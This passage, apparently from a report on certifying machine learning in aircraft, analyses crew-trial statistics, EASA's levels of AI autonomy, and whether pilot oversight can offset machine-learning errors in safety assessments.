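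If twenty crews take the test and all succeed, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. Even if 1 crew in 10 would let the engines run out of fuel, all twenty would succeed about 12 per cent of the time.

Rearranging the equation gives the number of successes needed to support a stricter limit:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or approximately 3 ÷ p

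To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, an applicant would have to test about 3,000 crews without a single failure. If one crew failed, the total would rise to about 4,700. A simulator that handled two crews a day, 250 days a year, would take six years to test the first 3,000. Testing to the fuel fault's target of 1 in 5,000 would take thirty years.

The same formula shows which problems small trials are likely to reveal. The table gives the chance that at least one crew in the trial will run into a problem, depending on how many crews in service it would affect.

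| Crews tested | Failure rate still possible after a clean result | Problem affects 1 crew in 2 | Problem affects 1 in 10 | Problem affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 88% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 45% | 97% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% | 88% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Five crews will almost certainly reveal a display problem that misleads half of pilots. They will probably miss one that misleads a tenth of pilots, and they have almost no chance of finding a problem that affects 1 pilot in 1,000.

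These calculations rest on four assumptions, none of which is quite true. They assume that the crews are a random sample of those who will fly the aeroplane, that each crew's result is independent of the others, that success is easy to define, and that crews are as likely to fail in the simulator as in service. Applicants choose pilots for variety and availability, and the pilots have just finished their training and expect something to happen. Flying the same five crews four times each doesn't produce twenty independent results, because the crews will remember the fault.

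### Comparing two flight decks

An applicant may want to show that crews do as well on a new flight deck as on the old one. Suppose they mishandle a failure 5 per cent of the time on one and 2.5 per cent on the other. The approximate number of crews needed for each flight deck is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0244) ÷ 0.000625 = about 900

The value 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula assumes that separate, independent crews fly each flight deck. Using the same crews for both might reduce the number needed, but the second failure would no longer surprise them.

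With twenty crews per flight deck, a trial would produce, on average, one failure on the worse design and half a failure on the better one. It could easily find no difference even though one design has twice the error rate of the other, so that result would be poor evidence that the two are equally safe.

Showing that two flight decks have nearly the same error rate takes even more crews. Suppose the true error rate is 5 per cent on both, and the applicant wants to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. With the same power and a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting a design that is one point worse, the applicant would need about 5,900 crews for each flight deck.

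Continuous measures such as response time need much smaller samples. About 16 crews per flight deck are enough to detect a difference in average response time as large as the normal spread between crews (one standard deviation). Comparing averages can be very useful to a designer, but it gives little information about the rare crew that takes ten seconds when the others take four, and a safety assessment may depend on that crew.

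Trials of a practical size can expose bad designs, but they can't prove that crews will rarely fail or that two flight decks are almost equally safe.

### The practitioners' reply

GAMA describes the aim of these trials as observing how different users interact with the design, including in unexpected ways. CATA recommends using more crews partly because they are likely to reveal a wider range of problems. People who run the trials could therefore fairly say that they aren't trying to estimate a failure rate.

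Practitioners also make the scenarios harder than ordinary flights. Few crews will meet the fuel fault with a generator out and a storm over the destination, so a design that works then should usually work in easier conditions. If crews were known to fail twenty times as often in the hard scenario, twenty successes in it would support an upper limit of about 0.7 per cent on the failure rate in ordinary conditions, instead of 14 per cent. But nobody has established that factor. A hard scenario may even make one kind of failure less likely, because a crew already dealing with trouble may be more alert than one halfway through a quiet night.

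Expert judgement can justify a design change when there are too few trials to estimate an error rate. If one crew in five closes the wrong valve and explains that two labels look alike, the designer can change the labels without testing more crews. Experts can also recognise a hazard that no crew happened to encounter. Their judgement is much less useful for supporting a claim of a very low failure rate. If the claim requires the equivalent of 3,000 successes and the trial provides twenty, the other 2,980 have to come from the experts' prior confidence.

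Service history is the strongest part of the reply. It covers ordinary crews on real flights in numbers that no simulator could match, and the FAA says that new designs are most often accepted by comparison with a design proven in service. But even service history includes too few cases of rare failures. In a fleet that flies 100 million hours, the fuel fault would occur about 500 times. If all 500 crews dealt with it, the result would support a crew failure rate below about 1 in 170, still far from 1 in 5,000.

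The FAA also warns that the comparison may be less useful when a new design significantly changes the level of automation or the pilots' duties. Hard scenarios, expert judgement and service history can justify confidence that a modest change to a familiar flight deck has not introduced an obvious new source of crew error. When the crew's job has changed, the service history comes from a different job, so the applicant has to rely much more on the experts and the few crews tested.

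## EASA's levels of AI and what each requires of the human role

Machine learning could change the crew's job more than earlier automation did, and EASA has tried to describe the new jobs in advance. Its fullest description is in the second issue of *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. The paper covers AI-based systems, meaning systems that contain at least one machine-learning model, but only where the models stop learning before approval. It lists objectives that EASA expects applicants to meet and suggests ways of meeting them. Applicants can use it as guidance until formal rules exist.

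### Who decides at each level

EASA's scale builds on a model that Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 2000. They divided the work a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. EASA gives higher levels to systems that do more of this work and need less approval from a person.

| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the human | One of EASA's examples |
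|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full | Better detection and display of nearby traffic |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports decisions | Full | An assistant that proposes where to divert |
| 2A: cooperation | Makes directed decisions and acts automatically | Full | An assistant that configures the aeroplane for an approach |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes supervised automatic decisions and acts on them | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
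| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a human safeguard | Limited, after an alert | One person on the ground overseeing several drones |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | A fully autonomous flight |

Authority here means the ability to decide without the other's approval. The four adjectives that EASA applies to automatic functions describe how much of it the person keeps:

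- **Directed.** The pilot can follow the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised.** The pilot can still follow the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions fairly independently. EASA expects the pilot and the system to share a picture of the situation.
- **Safeguarded.** A person oversees the operation and can overrule selected decisions when an alert shows that safety or security requires it.
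- **Non-supervised.** Nobody is involved, so nobody can overrule anything.

The pilot has less authority at Level 2B than at 2A, but EASA holds the human accountable for the operation at both. It regards accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. A pilot working with a 2B system would therefore answer for some decisions she didn't make. Captains already answer for much of what their co-pilots do, but a captain can ask a co-pilot what he was thinking and get an answer from someone with the same training.

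All of these definitions concern what a person is able to do. A pilot who can intervene in every action may still fail to notice when an action requires intervention, and a system's level doesn't depend on how often pilots notice.

### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and divides it into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps the pilot achieve the pilot's own goal. The designers divide the tasks in advance, and the system gives the pilot feedback on what it has decided or done. The pilot and system don't need a shared understanding of the situation or much communication. In collaboration, the pilot and system work towards a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks during the flight, so communication becomes essential.

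EASA uses two terms to distinguish level 2A from level 2B. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks the system could ever take on, and the allocation pattern is the set it has at a particular moment. In EASA's example, the scheme for an altitude-management system might include only the flaps, thrust, autopilot and pitch control surfaces. Within that scheme, the system might follow one pattern in cruise, managing only speed, and another in the initial climb, when it also controls the flaps and the aeroplane's attitude. The scheme is fixed at both levels. At 2A the designers also set the pattern in advance, whereas at 2B the pattern can change during the flight.

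EASA adds that a task can belong to the pilot or the system, but not both at once. This rule would have prohibited the situation at Nagoya, where the first officer and the autopilots were both controlling the aeroplane's pitch.

Dividing the tasks wouldn't remove every conflict. EASA illustrates collaboration with a descent in which the system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. But raising the nose slows the aeroplane, so each keeps disturbing the other's task. The autopilot and autothrottle at Amsterdam also had separate tasks, and one masked the other's error. The pilot in EASA's descent would still have to watch the speed, even though that task is formally assigned to the system.

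### Why the level stays the same

A system's level stays the same throughout a flight, although the pattern may change. EASA assigns each system the highest level it reaches at full capability. If a system only suggests diversion airports in cruise (1B) but automatically configures the aeroplane for landing (2A), it is classified as 2A from the start of the project. An applicant unsure which of two levels applies should assume the higher one.

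A system keeps one level throughout a flight because the level determines which objectives apply during development, and an engineer can't meet requirements that change with the phase of flight. Assigning the higher level also stops an applicant from classifying a system by its lowest-level function. But a fixed level doesn't help the pilot, who needs to know which tasks are hers at any given moment. Several of the accidents described earlier began when the crew was mistaken about this, a failure of mode awareness.

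An applicant should classify the tasks that the person and the system share at the highest level of interaction, rather than each small function within the system. Software that sorts pixels, for example, has no human supervisor, but EASA doesn't want applicants to classify it as Level 3B for that reason. The applicant also leaves out tasks that only the person performs and anything done by equipment without machine learning. An ordinary autopilot therefore has no AI level, even though it decides and acts while pilots watch it, much as a 2A system would.

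EASA uses the AI level together with the development assurance level, which covers severity, to decide how much an applicant has to do. The AI level alone does not show how dangerous a system is, since a 1A display could mislead a pilot into a fatal mistake and a 2A assistant could be in charge of something trivial.

### Four systems on the scale

EASA's paper includes several aircraft systems as test cases for the guidance. These cases show how much a system's AI level depends on how the system is used rather than on its technology.

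EASA gives radio-frequency suggestion as an example of Level 1B. The system proposes a frequency, and the pilot either accepts or changes it. Having these two options is enough to make the pilot's choice a decision.

The level is less clear if the pilot presses "accept" and the radio then tunes itself. In its overview, EASA says that the person carries out every action at Level 1, and it counts automatic execution of a course of action as Level 2A even when the person has chosen it. But its note on classification says that a Level 1 system may act automatically without changing level. Tuning a radio is hardly a course of action, so Level 1B seems sensible. An applicant would find it much harder to argue for 1B if pressing "accept" set off a ten-step diversion.

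EASA and the company Daedalean studied visual landing guidance, in which a camera and a neural network find the runway and work out the aeroplane's position relative to it. The same network could be used at different levels, depending on what the system does with its output. If the system only displays the result, it adds to the pilot's information, which fits 1A. If it also advised the pilot whether to continue or go around, it would move to 1B. If it steered the aeroplane through the autopilot, it would be at least 2A.

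Boeing has investigated an AI-based automatic taxiing system with EASA. On the paper's criteria, the system fits Level 2A if the pilot sets the route, the system steers and brakes along it, and the pilot can check its decisions and stop the aeroplane at any time. It would be Level 2B if it could also take over some decisions from the pilot and reallocate tasks between the two of them when a controller changed the route. It would be Level 3A if nobody were in the cockpit and a remote operator stepped in only after an alert.

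Proxima is an imagined case of a pilot teaming with an AI virtual co-pilot, which is EASA's standard example of level 2B. The two share goals, divide the tasks between them and talk in ordinary language, which lets them revise their plans. The système ranks above 2A because it takes over some authority to decide, and below 3A because a pilot is still in the cockpit and can intervene in every action. EASA places its virtual co-pilot in an aeroplane with a reduced crew.

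### Explanations a pilot can use

EASA considers the existing rules on flight-deck design sufficient for Level 1A, because the pilot's work hardly changes. From Level 1B upwards, it adds objectives on operational explainability, which is the system's ability to give its user understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it arrived at a result. Engineers and accident investigators also need explanations, but theirs can be far more detailed.

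The applicant first identifies what needs explaining for each relevant output. The explanation must be clear and unambiguous, and it must let the pilot judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. For a recommended diversion, it might include the goal, such as the shortest flight or the best weather, the factors the system used and the weight given to each, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of the weather data. EASA includes the source because two pilots working from different weather reports can disagree without knowing why.

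How much detail an explanation should give depends on the user's expertise and the situation. A long explanation takes time to absorb, but a very short one may not help the pilot understand. EASA wants designers to find a compromise and to let pilots ask for more detail.

The timing of an explanation matters as much. For example, the system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, which changes how the aeroplane flies, partly to avoid startling them. It can explain longer-term strategy while it is acting. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining anything until afterwards. Until then, the pilot has to rely on what she learned in training about how the system works, which EASA calls latent explainability.

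This is reasonable, since a pilot can't stop to read a long explanation during a stall. But the pilot then gets the least help with checking the system when there is the least time to recover from a wrong decision. The online experiment on explanations found a similar gap between easy decisions and hard ones.

EASA suggests that a user who trusts the system may accept a less detailed explanation, and that one who doesn't may want more. That is probably what people ask for, but they may need the reverse, because the pilot who trusts the system most is the least likely to catch its mistakes. EASA does recognise that explanations and trust are separate, since a user should trust a system less when its explanation shows that it is malfunctioning.

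The last of these objectives concern the system's operational domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work. The system monitors whether its inputs are within acceptable limits and how confident it is in its output. Users need training and procedures for handling any results of this monitoring, and they must be warned of unsafe conditions in time to act. The applicant must also ensure that each explanation is valid, which is demanding, and EASA suggests no particular method for doing so. A fluent explanation that doesn't match how the model reached its answer could be worse than no explanation.

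### A shared picture of the situation

The next group of objectives is mainly for collaboration. EASA uses the term "situation representation", and avoids "awareness", for the data a system holds about the aeroplane, its surroundings and its user, and for what it predicts from them. The applicant should give the system this representation, use it to strengthen the pilot's awareness, and enable pilot and system to share a picture of what is happening.

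The system should select what it tells the pilot. It can follow far more readings than a person can, so passing everything on would be useless. EASA wants the selection to depend on the phase of flight and on the pilot's requests and current task.

EASA also says that the shared picture of the situation should reflect the pilot's, and that the system should be able to modify its own on request. This keeps the human in charge, but the human can be wrong. The crew of Air France 447 never recognised that the aeroplane had stalled. To help them, a virtual co-pilot would have had to dispute their view rather than adopt it.

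EASA does provide for argument, in several objectives that the system would have to meet together:

- In a complex but normal situation, it detects that the pilot's strategy is poor, proposes a better one and gives reasons. If the pilot rejects the proposal, it has to work with the rejection.
- In an abnormal situation, it identifies the problem and its root cause, suggests a way to resolve it, and says what the operational consequences will be. It must also be able to take in the pilot's arguments.
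- When time is short, it detects poor decision-making, alerts the pilot and helps.
- Where procedures call for a second person to validate a decision, it asks the pilot to cross-check its own.

The objective on poor decisions is the most ambitious. EASA accepts that a decision can be judged only by the information the pilot had and the goals she was balancing, so the system would need to know both. EASA suggests the system might detect a time-critical situation from the phase of flight, how fast the pilot is operating the controls, or stress in her voice. A system that got this wrong would interrupt a competent pilot when she had little time to spare. EASA says that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives, and that it wrote them to prepare for technology that can.

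A separate EASA objective covers changes to the division of tasks. These range from a busy pilot asking the system to run one check to a pilot handing over radio communication for the rest of the flight. The pilot and the system both need information about every change as it happens, and about how much information the other has. On today's flight decks, two pilots manage this by assigning one of them to fly and the other to monitor, and by announcing aloud when they swap. EASA expects designers to define the roles in a collaborative system, so designers would make a decision that airlines now make through procedures and training.

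### Speech and gesture

If pilots are to talk to a system, its designers have to decide what kind of language it accepts. Natural language is ordinary conversation, so the pilot has no special commands to learn, but misunderstandings are more likely. Procedural language has a small vocabulary and a fixed word order, like the phrases pilots and controllers use on the radio. It leads to fewer errors, but remembering the commands takes effort.

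When a system uses natural language, EASA wants it to acknowledge the pilot's intentions and detect when the pilot has misunderstood something. EASA distinguishes failing to understand what someone said from wrongly inferring what they left unsaid. Possible signs of misunderstanding are an odd reply, the wrong control input, or the same request several times in quick succession. The system should then repeat the message with emphasis, add context or ask a question. It should also take turns, stay silent while the pilot is talking to a controller, and interrupt only for something more important.

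People tend to overestimate a machine that talks like a person, so EASA wants the system to inform users of its capabilities and limits. An ethics objective in EASA's November 2025 slides also requires applicants to ensure that a Level 2 system carries no risk of creating attachment in users or manipulating their behaviour.

Pilots must be able to turn natural language off and still get the information another way. EASA recommends switching to procedural language when a conversation is going badly, but it also notes that this won't help if the cockpit is noisy or stress is distorting the pilot's voice, because procedural commands are also spoken. Screens and ordinary controls therefore remain necessary.

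Pilots can't give commands by gesture when both hands are on the controls, and the same gesture may mean different things in different cultures. EASA suggests using opposite gestures for opposite commands, such as pointing a finger up to climb and down to descend. The system must ignore movements that a pilot makes merely while talking, and confirm the gestures it accepts. The confirmation shouldn't be red, because pilots associate red with warnings.

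Finally, the system should choose between speech, displays and touch according to what the pilot is doing, how tired or busy she is, and what she prefers. EASA wants it to propose such a change at first and let the pilot refuse. That seems wise, because an interface that changes unasked can easily cause an automation surprise.

### Errors and failures

EASA expects AI to bring new kinds of human error as well as errors of its own. Users may over-rely on a system that is nearly always right. A decision may be hard to judge because it draws on more data than a person can follow. Biased training data can produce bad decisions, and failures may spread in ways that nobody has trained for. New forms of interaction also lead to misunderstandings.

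The objectives that follow extend the approach of 25.1302. The applicant should make errors less likely, including errors in how the pilot and the system work together, and should design the system to tolerate those that remain. The design must provide opportunities to detect errors and an efficient way to inform the pilot of them. When something fails, the system should diagnose the failure, propose a solution, help the pilot carry it out, and keep a log for later analysis.

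EASA asks a system to diagnose its own failures by distinguishing between not working, working but giving inappropriate output, and working properly on unreliable information. A machine-learning system that gives a wrong output with high confidence may not detect any of these conditions.

### The evidence at each level

The objectives accumulate as the system takes on more of the work. Those for speech and gesture apply only if a design uses them.

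| Level | What EASA adds to the existing requirements | What the applicant would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Nothing specific to AI | The same as for other flight-deck equipment |
| 1B | Explanations in operation | Pilots can understand an explanation in time and use it to judge the advice |
| 2A | Feedback on decisions and actions, and objectives for errors and failures | Pilots have the information and the time to check or veto what the system does |
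| 2B | A shared picture, reasoned proposals and changes in the division of tasks | The system can detect problems, deal with a pilot's refusal and hand tasks over clearly |

EASA is much more specific about what the system should be able to do than about how to prove that it works with a pilot. Most of the objectives begin by requiring the applicant to design the system with a certain ability. An engineer could demonstrate many of these abilities on a test bench. For example, the engineer could play the system a misheard instruction and check whether it asks for clarification, but would need pilots to find out whether the question helps.

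The applicant must list the intended users, their responsibilities, and the training and skills it assumes they have. It should involve users' representatives in planning, design, testing and certification, and document their involvement. EASA also treats the guidance for 25.1302 as the starting point for both levels. Like that guidance, the objectives for AI set no success rate. An applicant could meet every objective for a 2B system without comparing the system's performance with that of the pilot alone or of two pilots.

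The system must record enough data to reconstruct its inputs, its outputs and its interactions with the user. These records must show deviations from expected behaviour, including those that occur while the system is working with a person, and allow the operator to follow trends over time. After an accident, they should also let investigators identify when cooperation broke down. If operators collected and analysed such data across a fleet, they could count how often pilots overruled a system and how often they should have. This could eventually provide better evidence, but only from aeroplanes already in service.

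### What EASA has proposed and what it has adopted

By September 2026, EASA had published a first formal proposal and a draft of the next concept paper, but it had not adopted any of these objectives as rules.

EASA's formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. A second proposal was due in 2026 to complete the task, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It is supposed to turn the general framework into requirements for particular areas of aviation. Ryan reported on 10 September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses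 or the second proposal.

Article 14 of the Act, in Section 2 of Chapter III, requires designers of high-risk systems to ensure that people can oversee those systems effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The degree of oversight should suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

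This rule applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the European Commission to take Section 2 into account when it makes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. Manufacturers will therefore meet the oversight requirement mostly by following rules that EASA prepares.

Levels 1 and 2 fit Article 14 fairly easily, since the person can refuse or overrule the system at both levels. Level 3B doesn't, because it has no overseer. The requirement to take Section 2 into account leaves lawmakers some room, but they will have to explain how people can effectively oversee a flight in which nobody is involved. Article 14 also relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias, although knowing about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it.

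EASA published the draft paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that the draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and to further techniques. These include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. The draft is the last concept paper that EASA planned under its current AI programme.

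EASA has also added a level below 1A, the lowest level in Issue 2. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct user and no link to a decision. The addition makes sense because a scale built around the human role needs a level for systems with little or no human role.

In the same conference paper, EASA states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Anyone who claims pilot credit should have to answer this question, and EASA now recommends asking it at the start of a project. It also says that the effort an applicant puts into assurance should match how heavily people will rely on the system. It adds that a tool used within an aviation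 company may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output.

### Tool or teammate

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, four months after EASA's second issue. The roadmap has no levels of human and machine authority like EASA's. One of its main distinctions is between AI that finishes learning before it enters service and AI that continues to learn. The FAA wants to introduce AI step by step, starting with less critical uses, and to work within existing safety requirements where it can.

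The FAA and EASA differ most visibly in how they describe AI. One of the FAA's guiding principles is to avoid personification. It treats AI as a tool that people design and use, and sees a risk that describing it as a human-like team member will confuse who is responsible for what. But EASA writes that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates".

The difference in substance is smaller. EASA also keeps a human accountable at Level 2, and it coined the term "situation representation" to avoid personifying machines, though it still uses "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

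EASA's vocabulary has some merit. A system that can change the division of tasks during a flight raises problems that an ordinary tool doesn't, such as whether the pilot or the system is doing a given task, and whether the other knows. Designers can draw on decades of research into these problems in human crews.

But the FAA's caution seems better founded when it comes to evidence. Calling a system a teammate suggests that it will notice when its partner is struggling, admit when it doesn't understand, and care about the outcome. These are assumptions about performance that no one has tested. The word could also encourage the overconfidence that EASA itself warns about in systems that talk. An applicant can avoid most of these problems by stating what the system will do without describing it as a colleague.

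### What pilots, industry and researchers object to

In *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, de Vos (2026) reports that the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations jointly argue that AI should support human decisions in aviation and must not replace them. This position is compatible with Level 1, and arguably with 2A, where the pilot keeps full authority. It is hard to reconcile with 2B, where the system takes some of the decisions, and impossible to reconcile with 3B. Critics will point out that pilots' unions have jobs to protect, but whether a pilot keeps authority is still a safety question.

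EASA calls its approach human-centred and says that AI can't be a reason to lower safety expectations, but it has still drafted guidance for Level 3. It seems to believe that industry will propose such systems anyway, and that applicants should know early what evidence they will have to provide.

EASA also surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI and published the results in September 2025 (EASA, 2025). Respondents rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. These figures are weak evidence about any particular use, because the average combines all eight and someone who rejected one may have welcomed the other seven. Their concerns, which are more informative, included the limits of AI's performance, accountability, and the loss of human skills when AI takes over tasks, which Bainbridge had described four decades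 earlier. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, responded that trust was critical and that the survey showed the need for a balanced regulatory framework.

The industry's comments have been milder. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the regulatory team at CAE, a company that trains pilots and makes flight simulators. The team describes the 2025 proposal as a completely new framework of high-level requirements that don't depend on a particular technology. Such requirements will stay relevant as technology changes and leave companies free to choose their methods, but a manufacturer can't tell from them how many crews it must test or what those crews must achieve.

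*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) places the important boundary between 2A and 2B. Up to 2A, AI is arguably just more automation. But no AI-based system in civil aviation today shares tasks on its own initiative, negotiates with its users and changes priorities, as a 2B system would. If that is right, EASA's main divisions are slightly misleading, because they group 2A and 2B together as "teaming" and separate both from Level 1.

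The study also identifies a problem that can arise below level 2B. Even a 1B assistant may reach its advice in a way that no amount of theoretical training would enable a pilot to follow, unless the system explains itself. A pilot can therefore have full formal authority but little practical ability to use it. On the scale, a pilot who accepts every recommendation because she can't assess any of them has the same authority as one who checks them all.

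The study describes principles of human oversight as sound but unlikely to be enough, and sets out detailed human factors requirements in eight areas, from design to organisational readiness. Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that aviation must define the authority under which an intelligent machine operates, as well as certify the machine. EASA's table partly addresses this, because an applicant must state how much authority the pilot keeps. It doesn't specify how much the pilot should keep, or what a system would have to demonstrate before it could have more.

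## Whether pilot oversight can offset machine-learning errors

A pilot can overrule any Level 1 or Level 2 system, so an applicant will want its safety assessment to rely on the pilot to catch the system's mistakes. This is already hard to justify for ordinary equipment, and it is harder for machine learning because a model can be wrong when every component is working and no alert has sounded.

### Errors without a fault

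EASA notes that conventional safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and rely on development assurance for software. Machine-learning errors don't fit this division. For example, a camera-based landing aid may use a neural network to find the runway and work out the aeroplane's position. Its developers adjust the network until it performs well on a large set of example images, and they expect it to be wrong on a small proportion of new ones. It can therefore mistake a taxiway for the runway without any broken part or faulty line of code. The usual software tests might not have helped either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that a single test case can exercise an entire neural network, in which case the standard measure of code coverage immediately reaches 100 per cent and means very little.

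An applicant has to estimate a model's error rate from data. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation on the draft industry standard for machine learning, still treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. But it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. A model could then count as correct even if it misplaced the runway on 1 approach in 10,000, provided its requirements allowed that. EASA acknowledges that such probabilities are difficult to fit into a safety analysis and need further study.

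### From test images to a failure rate

EASA's 2024 concept paper keeps the usual order of a safety assessment, from the functional hazard assessment to final verification, and adds steps for the model. The applicant lists how the output can be wrong and how to detect each error. The landing aid might detect no runway, select the wrong one, or find the right one but miscalculate the aeroplane's position. If it detects no runway, the guidance disappears and the crew will probably notice, but the other two failures look like normal operation.

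The applicant then chooses performance metrics that relate to the hazard. An average position error of 2 metres is not good enough if the aid is occasionally wrong by 80 metres. The applicant also has to convert the metric into a failure probability, which depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose the network is wrong on 1 image in 1,000. If the bad images were scattered at random, conventional software that compares successive images could reject nearly all of them. If they came in runs that lasted a whole approach, 1 approach in 1,000 would have bad guidance throughout, and comparing images would not help because they would all agree. EASA asks applicants to analyse how processing after the network changes the failure probabilities. *CoDANN II*, a study of neural networks by EASA and Daedalean that includes a camera system for detecting other aircraft, also covers this kind of filtering.

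A margin for unseen data comes next. Models usually perform better on the examples used in training than on new ones, and the difference is called the generalisation gap:

error on new data ≤ error on known data + generalisation gap

If the aid errs on 0.8 approaches in 10,000 in the known data, and the applicant can show that the gap is no more than 0.2 in 10,000, the assessment should use 1 in 10,000. Sometimes the lowest limit the applicant can prove for the gap is still too high for the design to meet its target. The applicant then has to constrain the training further or change the architecture.

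EASA cautions that these errors are averages, so it wants the applicant to look for conditions in which errors concentrate and to deal with them, for instance by restricting where the system may operate. This advice matters a great deal for pilot credit.

To support an estimated error rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, an applicant would need about 30,000 independent, representative approaches without an error. Hundreds of images from one approach don't count as hundreds of independent trials, because they show the same runway in the same light and weather.

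The applicant also has to list the sources of uncertainty and sort them into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a training set with no snow-covered runways, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it will remain however much data the developers collect. Haze can cause both types. Training on more hazy images may improve the network, but it can't restore contrast lost before the light reaches the camera. The same haze also limits what the pilot can see.

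### Inputs the model was not built for

All of these estimates assume that the aid is working within its operational domain. The model has a more detailed version of this, called the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) explains that developers use the design domain to decide what data they need and to check whether a data set is complete. For the landing aid, the operational domain might specify daylight and a minimum visibility, while the design domain would add the brightness and contrast of the images.

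Inputs can still fall outside these limits because a sensor fails or the aeroplane goes somewhere unexpected. EASA wants applicants to provide monitoring that detects this and functions that keep the flight safe when it happens. It suggests using a separate detector to decide whether an image is unlike anything in the training data, which is much harder than checking a temperature against a limit.

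A detector that flags inputs outside the domain the applicant defined is useful, but it won't catch the model's errors on inputs within that domain. If the domain includes haze, for example, the detector won't flag an approach in haze, even if the network fails to find the runway.

### The benchmark and the ceiling

EASA's benchmark is that the risk from introducing AI should be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system. To be of much use, the comparison has to include how often crews miss each system's errors. In a hypothetical example, a conventional landing aid fails on 1 approach in 10,000 and displays a warning flag when it does. If 1 crew in 1,000 misses the flag, a failure goes unnoticed on 1 approach in 10 million. A neural network might err equally often but show no flag, and 1 crew in 10 might miss its errors. An error would then go unnoticed on 1 approach in 100,000,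 which is a hundred times as often, although the two machines are equally reliable.

EASA also limits how much may depend on a model. At first it will accept only applications in which the AI constituent, the part of the system that contains the model, has no items at IDAL A or B. The highest level allowed is therefore C, the grade for software that can contribute to a major failure condition. EASA says the industry has little operating experience with the guidance and applicants still lack ways to meet some of the most demanding objectives. It plans to revisit the limit later. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, early approvals will also be limited to supervised learning, in which a model trains offline on labelled examples. They say the guidance doesn't yet fully address unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

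Applicants also can't reduce the assurance level of items within the AI constituent. This prevents them from building a level C function out of two level D networks that check each other, which the usual allowance for independent items might permit. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule more broadly, saying that a model gets no reduction for being a small part of a larger system. EASA's wording covers items inside the constituent, which seems to allow a conventional item outside it to carry a higher level.

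Credit for the pilots' response matters much more because of the ceiling on machine learning's assurance level. If an unnoticed position error could cause a crash, the failure condition is catastrophic, and software that could cause it alone needs level A, which rules out machine learning. But if specialists accept that the crew will notice the error and go around, the applicant may be able to grade the condition major and use level C. Whether the model may fly at all could then depend on a judgement about the crew. EASA has not clearly ruled this out, because it wants to stay as close as possible to existing safety assessments, in which applicants may assume that the crew carries out its response.

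An American project applied the same reasoning to an easy case. Collins Aerospace developed a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the function was classified at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. The company and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance. The classification seems reasonable because a poor altitude normally just wastes fuel, the crew has minutes to think about the recommendation, and a controller has to clear the climb, none of which is true of a landing aid.

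### What the newer documents say about oversight

EASA comes closest to a rule on oversight in the ethics section of its concept paper. It considers any system that could create over-reliance unacceptable in aviation. EASA distinguishes over-reliance from ordinary reliance by whether the user can still oversee the system, and applicants must verify through tests that users can. This requirement is useful, but a safety assessment also needs an estimate of how often people who can catch an error actually do.

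| Document | Limits on machine learning | Treatment of human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024) | No items at level A or B, and no reduction of level within the AI constituent | Tests must verify that users can oversee the system |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 (2025) | An initial limit on criticality, and no learning in operation | Operators must understand the system's limits and be able to intervene |
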